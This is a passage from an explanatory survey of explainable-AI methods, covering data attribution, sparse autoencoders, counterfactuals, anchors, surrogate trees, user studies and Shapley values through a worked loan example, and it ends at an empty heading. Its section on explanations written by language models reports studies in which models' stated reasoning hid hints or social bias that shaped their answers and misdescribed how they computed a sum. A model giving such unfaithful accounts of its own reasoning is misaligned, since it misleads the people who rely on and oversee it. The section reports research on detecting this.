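Datamodels rely on retraining too, but they leave out many examples at a time. An analyst trains many models on different subsets of the data, then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were included. Each example's coefficient is its attribution. This retraining takes a great deal of computation, and TRAK estimates the same kind of coefficients with less. TracIn avoids retraining by following the original training run and adding up, step by step, how well the gradients of the training example and the test case align. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) optimises the finished model in two opposite directions and ranks the training examples by how much their loss changes.

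Retraining can also be used to check the estimates. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of the small language model GPT-2, each trained on half the text. For each version, it adds up the influence scores to predict the loss, then compares the prediction with the version's actual loss. This tests predictions about large groups, so a method could do well and still misjudge single examples.

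Even asking what would happen if a training example were deleted can be ambiguous. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that the question is incomplete until someone specifies what to change, what happens to data collected afterwards, and which result to measure. The second point matters for a lender that keeps learning from its own loans, because deleting an early borrower's record could change whom the lender approves next, and therefore which repayment records it sees.

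### Training examples in large language models

Influence methods now run on large language models, but they often fail to find the documents one would expect. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, a 2025 test on models with 7 and 35 billion weights found a document supporting a given fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Another 2025 study found that BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, was better than an influence method at retrieving documents that state a fact.

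The influence scores may still be correct despite these results. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the training data that led the model to make it. A document can do either without the other. BM25 searches for supporting documents, and influence functions are supposed to find contributing ones.

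Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that separates the two better. They trained one model on the full text and another on the same text without any sentence that had a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They then examined cases that only the first model got right, where the removed sentences must have made the difference. The training examples ranked highest by influence methods were relevant on average, but many did not have the property itself. The results varied with the property, model size and method.

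Some of those apparent misses may be correct. Earlier experiments that filtered training text found that a model could learn an unusual construction, such as "a beautiful five days", from related constructions without seeing the construction itself. The largest training set in the new test had 5.6 billion tokens, which is small by current standards, so the findings may not apply to frontier models.

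Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a more specific cause of failure. They taught a model with 4 billion weights a set of invented facts, which it could only have learned from the documents they supplied. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. For EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, the share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

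The evidence in each document was concentrated in a few tokens, and the standard calculation diluted it by averaging over the whole text. The usual loss made this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

A token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 therefore keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes raised the share of correct documents from 0.01 to 1.00 for one simple gradient method. Log-odds also improved results by up to 4.9 times on an existing benchmark that checks attributions by retraining. But the perfect score comes from invented facts with distinctive names, and real training data are much less tidy.

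The target matters here too. Most influence methods explain the loss on a particular text, whereas *Concept Influence* (2026) can explain any behaviour that a differentiable function can measure. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that targeting the loss tends to turn up examples related to generic ideas in the question, while targeting a concept finds the examples behind a specific trait more directly.

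A high influence score is still a weak guide to what will happen if a developer changes the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of data attribution is explanation, because the examples that most influenced a model need not be the ones it should learn from next. For now, influence scores seem best suited to identifying suspect documents, which a developer can test by retraining the model without them.

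### Internal components

Components are parts of the model itself, such as single neurons, layers, or the attention heads that move information between tokens in a language model. An analyst with access to the model's internals can switch a component off or change its activations and observe the effect.

In the lending formula, the interaction between savings and the guarantor is a single component. Removing the terms 3·min(I, 1), S and 2·S·G in turn lowers the applicant's score by 3, 1 and 2, a total of 6. The 2 points that we could not assign to savings or the guarantor belong to the term 2·S·G.

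However, the lender could write the same formula as 3·min(I, 1) + S·(1 + 2·G). Each applicant's score would stay the same, but the formula would now have two terms, worth 3 points each. Attributions to components therefore depend on how a model computes its output as well as on the output itself. This dependence is useful to an engineer who wants to repair the model but of little interest to an applicant.

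Analysts can easily mislabel neurons when they go by what activates them. For example, an analyst might find a neuron that is active whenever a bird's wings are visible and call it the wing neuron, but Freiesleben and König point to research in which disabling such a neuron barely changed the network's predictions. One reason is that common training techniques, such as randomly switching off neurons, discourage a network from relying on any single one. Freiesleben and König also doubt that networks learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, while a network that only has to classify pictures doesn't need to communicate and can often use shortcuts.

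Sparse autoencoders look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. If a is the layer's activations, z the list of features and â the reconstruction, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. An analyst then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and names it, for example "legal language". Unlike with TCAV, nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. But the reconstruction is imperfect, so the features leave part of what the layer does unexplained, and each name is only a guess based on examples.

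Sparse autoencoders did poorly in direct comparisons with other methods in 2025. *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma 2 language models and for steering the models' output towards them. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. A much simpler method, subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, was better at detection. Researchers at Google DeepMind likewise found that ordinary linear classifiers spotted harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind better than sparse-autoencoder features did. In these tests the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders may still help find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but a feature's appealing label is not evidence that the feature drives the model's behaviour.

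### Attribution as one problem

Separate research communities developed the methods for features, training examples and components. Zhang and colleagues argue that all three are solving the same problem, which is to give each driver a score for its effect on an output. They also show that the same few techniques recur:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
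| Change or remove one driver | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Saliency maps | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

This supports classifying drivers and extraction mechanisms separately, because neither determines the other. It also explains why the same weaknesses recur across different drivers. Removing one driver at a time misses interactions between training examples, just as it does between features. COAR also misses interactions between components, because it estimates the effect of removing several by adding up their individual scores.

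Gaps in such a table suggest new methods. Zhang and colleagues point out that second derivatives are common in attribution to features and training examples but not yet in attribution to components. They also mention a mathematical framework that treats eight feature attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as ways of approximating the model near one input. Its extension to training examples and components is still a hypothesis.

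The table has no column for concepts, though TCAV would fit in the gradient row. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some other methods, including sparse autoencoders, don't fit their categories. They also discuss the view that the three fields should stay separate because each has its own aims and points of comparison. Data attribution, for example, is compared with other ways of selecting training data, which don't explain predictions.

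The scores are not interchangeable, even though the methods share techniques. Removing a feature means running the same model on a different input, removing a training example produces a different model, and removing a component leaves a damaged version of the original. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prediction for which feature attribution shows no reliance on a sensitive feature, but component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern, which an auditor who checked only the features would miss.

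## The family: the form the explanation takes

An explanation's family is the form it takes. Two explanations with the same target and drivers can support different conclusions if they belong to different families. The table shows an explanation from each main family that the refused loan applicant could receive. The applicant has an income of 2, savings of 1 and a guarantor, and scored 6 when the lender requires 7.

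| Family | Explanation for the applicant | What the applicant can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | Income 3, savings 2, guarantor 1 | How the six points divide among the features |
| Effect curve | A graph of the score against savings | What the score would be at any level of savings |
| Rule | Nobody with savings below 4/3 gets a loan | Which other applicants the lender would refuse |
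| Surrogate tree | A short flow chart of the lender's decisions | Roughly how the lender decides in general |
| Counterfactual | With savings of 4/3, the lender would have approved | One change that would reverse the decision |
| Example | An approved applicant had an income of 1, savings of 2 and a guarantor | How the lender treated a comparable case |
| Written text | "Your savings were too low" | It depends on how someone produced the text |

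### Scores, heat maps and effect curves

Importance scores are among the most common post-hoc explanations, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). A heat map belongs to the same family and colours each pixel or word by its score. The scores in the table are Shapley values, measured against the applicant with no income, savings or guarantor.

These scores describe how the applicant got to 6, and they are a poor guide to getting to 7. Income has the largest score, but a higher income would add nothing, so an applicant who read the scores as advice might waste a year looking for a better-paid job.

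An effect curve avoids this mistake by showing the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The applicant's income curve rises from 3 to 6 as income increases from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The savings curve is the straight line 3 + 3S, which reaches 7 at savings of 4/3.

Curves that average over many people can hide interactions. The savings line has a slope of 3 for applicants with a guarantor and 1 for those without. If half the applicants have a guarantor, the average slope is 2, which is wrong for every applicant. Drawing one line per applicant, or one per group, solves the problem here, but with dozens of interacting features it's hard to know which groups to draw.

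### Rules

A rule gives conditions under which the model's output stays the same, or nearly always does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced the best-known method for finding such rules, two years after they introduced LIME. An anchor is a rule A that holds for the case x and has high precision. If z is a random altered input and d is the model's decision, then

precision(A) = P(d(z) = d(x), given that A holds for z)

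coverage(A) = P(A holds for z)

Precision is how often the rule gives the right answer when it applies, and coverage is how often it applies. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least a chosen threshold, usually 0.95.

Suppose that all loan applicants have an income of at least 1, half have a guarantor, and savings are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Three possible rules for predicting a refusal are:

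| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Savings below 4/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Savings below 1.48 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Savings below 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The second rule wins at a threshold of 0.95, although it is wrong about applicants who have a guarantor and savings between 4/3 and 1.48. These applicants would get the loan, so a lender that published the rule as an explanation would misinform them. The figures also depend on the random inputs, so the same rule would have a different precision with a different mix of applicants.

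The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the method can't try them all. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it queries the model on random inputs that satisfy each candidate rule and keeps the ten most precise candidates. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision passes the threshold with statistical confidence.

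Anchors can expose troubling behaviour. One model predicted that a released prisoner would be re-arrested if he was male, black and unmarried, had one to five prior offences and had not committed a crime against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions.

Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary, where almost any change to the input alters the output. When a model gave one person a 57% chance of a high income, the anchor needed nine conditions, though the data had only twelve features. It was accurate but applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's scores may be more informative in such cases, though readers may still apply them too widely.

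### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree covers every case but is wrong about some of them. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik described an early method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It imitates a neural network with a decision tree of at most 15 questions.

An ordinary tree algorithm learns only from recorded cases, so few are left when it chooses the lower branches. TREPAN can generate more cases and label them with the network, so it uses at least 1,000 to choose each split. It draws each feature's value separately from the training data, subject to the conditions that lead to that branch, so the generated cases may combine values in ways that no real case does.

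TREPAN next extends the branch with the largest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those cases on which tree and network agree. Its questions can combine conditions, as in "are at least two of these three things true?" Craven and Shavlik compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds a tree directly from the data:

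| Data | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The fidelity column matters most for an explanation. On the promoter data, the tree disagreed with the network on one case in seven, and a reader of the tree would not know which cases those were. Craven and Shavlik counted the questions and symbols in each tree to judge how easy it was to understand, so the results don't show whether people understood the trees.

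For applicants with an income of at least 1, a tree with three questions can reproduce the lender's decisions exactly. It refuses anyone with savings below 4/3, approves the rest if they have a guarantor, and approves those without one only if their savings are at least 4. For lower incomes, the required savings rise smoothly as income falls, so a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate the boundary in steps.

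### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard way to find a counterfactual. Given a case x and a desired output y′, the search looks for the altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, the second penalises moving far from the original case, and λ sets the balance between them. A program solves for x′ with λ fixed, then raises λ and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

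The distance is

dist(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values of feature k and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change in a feature that varies a lot count for less. Adding up absolute changes, rather than squared ones, tends to give answers that alter only a few features, which are easier to read.

For the refused applicant, the desired score is 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the divisor be 1 for every feature. More income would increase the distance without raising the score, so the best x′ leaves income at 2. The applicant already has a guarantor, so only savings remain. The score is 3 + 3S′, and the quantity to minimise is

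λ·(3S′ − 4)² + |S′ − 1|

Between S′ = 1 and S′ = 4/3, the derivative is 6λ(3S′ − 4) + 1. Setting it to zero gives S′ = 4/3 − 1/(18λ).

| λ | Savings S′ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.278 | 6.833 |
| 10 | 1.328 | 6.983 |
| 100 | 1.333 | 6.998 |

The search approaches 7 from below, and the lender approves nobody below 7, so an applicant who followed the result exactly would just miss the loan. The lender should therefore round up, for example to savings of 1.34. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) examines counterfactuals that give a lower and an upper bound for each feature instead of a single value, and hypothesises that these ranges are the most effective type for helping people understand a model. For this applicant, a range such as "savings between 1.34 and 2" would also be safer.

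### Plausible and actionable changes

The search can return a case that couldn't exist. Suppose the MAD of savings is 0.5. Raising savings by 1/3 is then a distance of 2/3. A program that treats the guarantor as an ordinary number can reach a score of 7 by setting G to 1.5, a distance of only 0.5. It would therefore choose that change, even though the applicant can't add half a guarantor.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but with a plain squared distance the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1. They then ran the search once for each permitted value of race and kept the closer result. But the suggested grade averages still included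 −1.6 and 8.4, because the distance counted a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point.

Dividing by each feature's standard deviation brought the grades back into a normal range. Using the MAD distance left the grades unchanged, so the counterfactuals changed only the exam score and, for the two black students among the five examples, race to white. The changes to race are evidence that the network's predictions depended on it, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

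Plausibility is harder to define for images. A change too small for a person to see can make a network classify a picture as something else. This change, called an adversarial perturbation, solves the same kind of minimisation problem as a counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a human viewer. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

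A change can also be plausible but impossible for the person concerned. Consider a second applicant with an income of 2, savings of 1 and no guarantor, who scores 4. There are two ways to reach 7:

- raise savings to 4, at a distance of 3
- find a guarantor and raise savings to 4/3, at a distance of 4/3

The second option is closer, but it is useless to someone who knows nobody willing to sign. A lender can deal with both problems by restricting the search:

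minimise dist(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 7, x′ ∈ P and x′ ∈ A(x)

P is the set of plausible cases, here those with non-negative income and savings and G equal to 0 or 1. A(x) is the set of cases this applicant could reach. A program can enforce P fairly easily for a three-box form, but only the applicant knows much about A(x). Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which seems sensible.

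Their method also changes features independently, although in reality changing one often affects others. They defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and that people can also use counterfactuals to check for errors in their records. If the lender had recorded savings of 1 when the true figure was 2, the applicant would spot the error straight away from the counterfactual. The defence is weaker when someone uses a counterfactual to plan. In one of their examples, a patient learns what their predicted diabetes risk would be at a different insulin level, but a patient can't simply choose an insulin level, and a treatment that changes it may change other things too.

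### Examples and prototypes

An example-based explanation shows the reader other cases, usually either the most similar ones and their outcomes, or prototypes, which are typical members of a class. Such explanations need no numbers or technical vocabulary, and *Comparables XAI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which they outperformed attributions for that reason.

But the reader has to work out which differences matter. If the refused applicant is shown the approved one, with an income of 1 and savings of 2, they might wonder whether the lender prefers people with low incomes. *Comparables XAI* proposes connecting the example to the case through a series of counterfactual steps. Lowering the refused applicant's income from 2 to 1 leaves the score at 6, and then raising savings from 1 to 2 takes it to 9, so savings account for the whole difference in score.

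Prototypes describe a class better than they explain an unusual decision. A typical refused applicant may have a low income and no guarantor, and showing that example to this applicant would only confuse them. Koh and Liang found that a case similar to the one being explained did not necessarily influence the model.

### Form and content

Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, say explanations are most commonly presented as numbers, text, pictures and examples. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* sorts methods into numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed types. Both lists mix what information the explanation contains with how the reader sees it.

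The applicant's scores of 3, 2 and 1 could appear in a table, in a bar chart or in the sentence "Income contributed three of your six points, savings two and your guarantor one" without any change in content. That sentence and "You would have got the loan with savings of 1.34" are both text, but only the second helps the applicant to get a loan. It is clearer to reserve "family" for scores, rules, counterfactuals and so on, and to treat the choice between words and pictures as presentation.

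Presentation still affects readers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes one in which people had a better experience with text than with pictures. Putting scores into words can also introduce errors. The statement "Income was the main reason for your refusal" is false because the income received the maximum points, even though it sounds like a fair summary of the scores.

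### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write an explanation by putting another method's results into words or by giving reasons for its own output. Bello and colleagues recommend language models for making explanations accessible to people without technical training. When the model is describing another method's results, someone can check the text against those results, and would catch the false sentence about income.

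A model generates a text explanation of its own answer in the same way it generates the answer, so there are no separate results to check. Researchers have to test the explanation's faithfulness by changing the input and seeing whether the explanation reflects what affected the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. The models wrote this reasoning before answering, so it could have influenced the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward.

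In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues compared the ideas a model cited in its explanations with those that changed its answers when the researchers edited the question. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a simpler mismatch in how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

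The percentages may differ for newer models, and a planted hint is not a typical influence. But all three studies found explanations that read well and were wrong or incomplete about what the model did. A plausible self-explanation is therefore weak evidence about a model's reasons. For the loan applicant, it would be safer to have a language model put into words a counterfactual that a search had already found.

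### Which family helps people most?

Experiments comparing families have had mixed results. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that some forms help people predict a model's output, while others make no difference or are associated with worse predictions. It also cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME using 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw some of a model's predictions with one or two explanations, then predicted its output for new cases. They were told to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The table shows how many cases they answered and how many of those answers were right.

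| Task and number of explanations | LIME: answered | LIME: right | Anchors: answered | Anchors: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 89.2% | 68.3% | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Income, two | 78.5% | 89.9% | 62.3% | 87.4% |
| Re-arrest, one | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Re-arrest, two | 63.1% | 72.9% | 45.4% | 95.8% |
| Questions about image 1, one | 71.5% | 57.5% | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Questions about image 2, one | 54.2% | 76.3% | 27.3% | 98.9% |

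Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise precision, on which anchors were well ahead in four comparisons and slightly behind in two. The students also answered faster with anchors, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. But multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives a rough share of all cases that the students predicted correctly, and LIME was ahead on that measure in every comparison, with about 61% against 43% on the first task. Anchors mainly helped students know when not to answer, which is valuable if a wrong guess has serious consequences but less so if people have to decide every case anyway.

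In two studies from 2025, participants had to make a decision on every loan application. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) assigned 288 people to six equal groups. One group had no AI, one saw only an AI's prediction, and the other four each saw the prediction with one type of explanation (examples, importance scores, rules or counterfactuals). After eight practice applications, each person judged eight more, and the AI was right on five of them.

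No family improved accuracy at the researchers' preset threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by importance scores (p = 0.035). But people rated counterfactuals harder to understand than importance scores, so these ratings did not predict which helped more.

Cau and Spano also looked at the AI's right and wrong predictions separately. They suggest that counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right, but their figures seem to fit better with counterfactuals helping people to reject bad advice without affecting their use of good advice. If wrong predictions are the reference case in their statistical model, as seems likely from the coefficients, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by only 0.03 when it was right. This analysis was unplanned and covered only eight applications, so it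 can't establish the effect.

The same study found some evidence that an explanation's content matters separately from its presentation. The examples and counterfactuals had nearly identical layouts, with three comparison cases and the differences highlighted, yet only the counterfactuals showed signs of an effect. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer influence than any explanation. On one application where the AI was confident and wrong, 85% of people followed it.

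Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, had 179 people judge four loan applications based on records from a Dutch lender, before and after seeing an explanation. Each person saw importance scores, rules or counterfactuals, and was told that the AI was either 96% or 63% accurate. It was actually right on two of the four applications. Both the explanation family and the stated accuracy significantly affected people's decisions. But with only four applications, the result may depend heavily on the particular cases. Chae and colleagues also added some partly random applicant details, so the explanations may have been less sensible than those for a real lender's model.

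### Preference and understanding

People sometimes prefer the form of explanation they perform better with. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations and predicted a system's decisions slightly better with them. But preferences change with the situation. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) asked 17 people about explanations for the behaviour of smart environments, which follow rules to control devices. Participants favoured causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem.

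The type of task can reverse a preference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports a study in which people trusted rules more than examples when making decisions, but examples more than rules in a proxy task (a simplified substitute for the real one). The students' preference for anchors came from predicting a model's output, so it may not hold for loan officers.

An explanation that is easy to understand can also be easy to over-interpret. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of accurate explanation for one of two simple models: importance scores, a picture of the model's decision boundary, a counterfactual and the model's structure. For each explanation, participants judged one statement it supported and one it did not address.

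They understood importance scores and boundary pictures best, but were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Those who did tended to be overconfident. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading, although some readers might wrongly assume that the features in a counterfactual are the most important ones. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits explicitly. For example, the lender could add a note to the applicant's scores saying that they do not show what would happen if income rose.

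Better decisions do not prove that people learned anything from an explanation's content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Some saw two similar examples, some a LIME heat map, and some a heat map that highlighted words at random. All three, including the random heat map, reliably improved people's decisions. An experiment that compares families therefore needs a control group that sees a meaningless explanation, as well as one that sees no explanation.

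## Extraction by changing inputs and observing outputs

Some extraction mechanisms only require a tester to submit altered inputs to the model and record the outputs. This works on any model, but the result depends on how the tester alters the inputs, and there are many reasonable ways to do that.

### Three choices

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee show that 26 methods share one idea, which is to measure how the output changes when some features are missing. They call these methods removal-based explanations. Three choices define each one:

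- how to remove a feature
- which output to observe
- how to summarise the results

To remove a feature, the tester must replace its value with something else, such as zero or a value from another person's record. By choosing which output to observe, the tester also chooses the target of the explanation. The tester then has to summarize the results, because n features form 2ⁿ different sets, which is too many to read the output for each one.

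| Method | Removal | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Average output when the feature is present |
| Permutation importance | Values from other cases | Loss over a dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other cases | One prediction | Shapley values |
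| SAGE | Values from matching cases | Loss over a dataset | Shapley values |
| LIME, for tables | Random replacement values | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| Extremal Perturbations | Blurring | One prediction | A set of features that keeps the output high |

Any method of removing features can be combined with any choice of model output and any way of summarising the results, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee tried more than 60 new combinations. Some methods remove information only partly. For example, a mountain is still recognisable in a blurred photograph. Feature ablation avoids stand-in values by retraining the model without the feature, but it compares several models instead of explaining the one in use.

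### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest summary is the effect of removing each feature alone. For the refused loan applicant, this gave 3 for income, 3 for savings and 2 for the guarantor. These effects add up to 8, although the score is 6, because the two points from the interaction between savings and the guarantor count twice. Adding each feature alone to the zero baseline leaves those two points out and gives a total of 4.

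Removing one feature at a time can also miss features completely. Suppose a model returns the larger of two numbers and both are 1. Removing either number leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both would lower the output to 0.

Permutation importance measures a feature's importance across a whole dataset by shuffling that feature's values and calculating how much the model's error grows. Suppose the lender tests its formula on the refused applicant (income 2, savings 1, guarantor), who scores 6, and the approved one (income 1, savings 2, guarantor), who scores 9, and that both scores are correct. Swapping their savings also swaps their scores, so each is wrong by 3 and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 9. Swapping their incomes changes nothing, because both incomes earn the maximum points.

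Income therefore has a permutation importance of zero here, although removing it entirely would lower either applicant's score by 3 points. The zero is correct for these two people, but it isn't a general fact about the formula, since a dataset with some incomes below 1 would give a different value.

### Shapley values

Shapley values solve the problem of the totals by considering every order in which the features could be added. For each order, the tester starts from the baseline, adds the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. Three features have six possible orders.

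| Order | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Income, guarantor, savings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Savings, income, guarantor | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Savings, guarantor, income | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Guarantor, income, savings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Guarantor, savings, income | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two interaction points go to savings or guarantor, whichever is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets one point on average. The values add up to 6 because every row adds up to 6.

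The general formula groups the orders by which features have already arrived. If T is a set of features that does not include feature i, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are present, then

φᵢ = Σ over T of [|T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T with i) − v(T)]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in T come before i.

Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. He proved that it is the only division that satisfies four axioms, which Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, state as follows:

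- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of several games, the values are the same weighted sum of the values in those games.

The lending formula shows how these axioms leave only one answer. Linearity lets us divide up each term separately. Savings and the guarantor make no difference to 3·min(I, 1), so the dummy axiom gives them zero and efficiency gives all 3 points to income. In the same way, the term S gives 1 point to savings. The term 2·S·G is worth 2 points when savings and the guarantor are both present and nothing otherwise, so symmetry gives them 1 point each. The totals are 3 points for income, 2 for savings and 1 for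 the guarantor.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different set of properties and again found that only Shapley values satisfy them all. This does not prove that SHAP gives the correct explanation, although it is often taken as proof. The properties determine how to divide v but not which v to use, and v depends on how the tester removes features.

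### Approximating Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require the output for every set of features, so each extra feature doubles the number of outputs needed. Three features need 8 outputs, 20 need about a million, and 30 about a billion. If the stand-in values come from 100 other cases, each output takes up to 100 queries. According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, the exact calculation is infeasible for most problems with more than 15 or 20 features.

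One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, instead treats the problem as a regression. It looks for the scores φ that minimise

Σ over T of w(T) · [v(T) − φ₀ − Σ over i in T of φᵢ]²

where w(T) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |T|) · |T| · (n − |T|)]

Here φ₀ is the output with no features present, and C(n, |T|) is the number of sets of the same size as T. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the baseline and the actual prediction exactly. In the lending example, the other six sets each have a weight of 1/3. The best-fitting scores that add up to 6 are 3, 2 and 1, which are wrong by one point for four of the six sets.

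The weights become very uneven as the number of features grows. With 12 features, a set containing one feature has about 250 times the weight of a set containing six.

If the tester queries every set, the regression gives exact Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP queries a sample of the sets. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows to include every set. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more accurate than sampling orders for two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using only 3 of 100.

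*Adalina* (2026) proves that, for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, the number of queries needed grows no faster than n log n / ε², where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error can therefore take four times as many queries. The paper's own method removes the log n factor. *PolySHAP* (2026) instead adds interaction terms to the regression, so that the fitted model can follow the original more closely.

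TreeSHAP is faster, but it works only for decision trees and models built from them. When a tree splits on a missing feature, the original version follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases that reached the split. For example, if a tree splits on whether savings are at least 4/3 and a third of those cases fell below that, TreeSHAP gives the lower branch a weight of 1/3 and the upper branch 2/3. TreeSHAP is model-specific because it has to read the tree, even though it produces the same kind of score as KernelSHAP.

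TreeSHAP also avoids sampling noise. Thackshanaramana ran it ten times on the same input and got identical values, whereas KernelSHAP's values varied slightly.

### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

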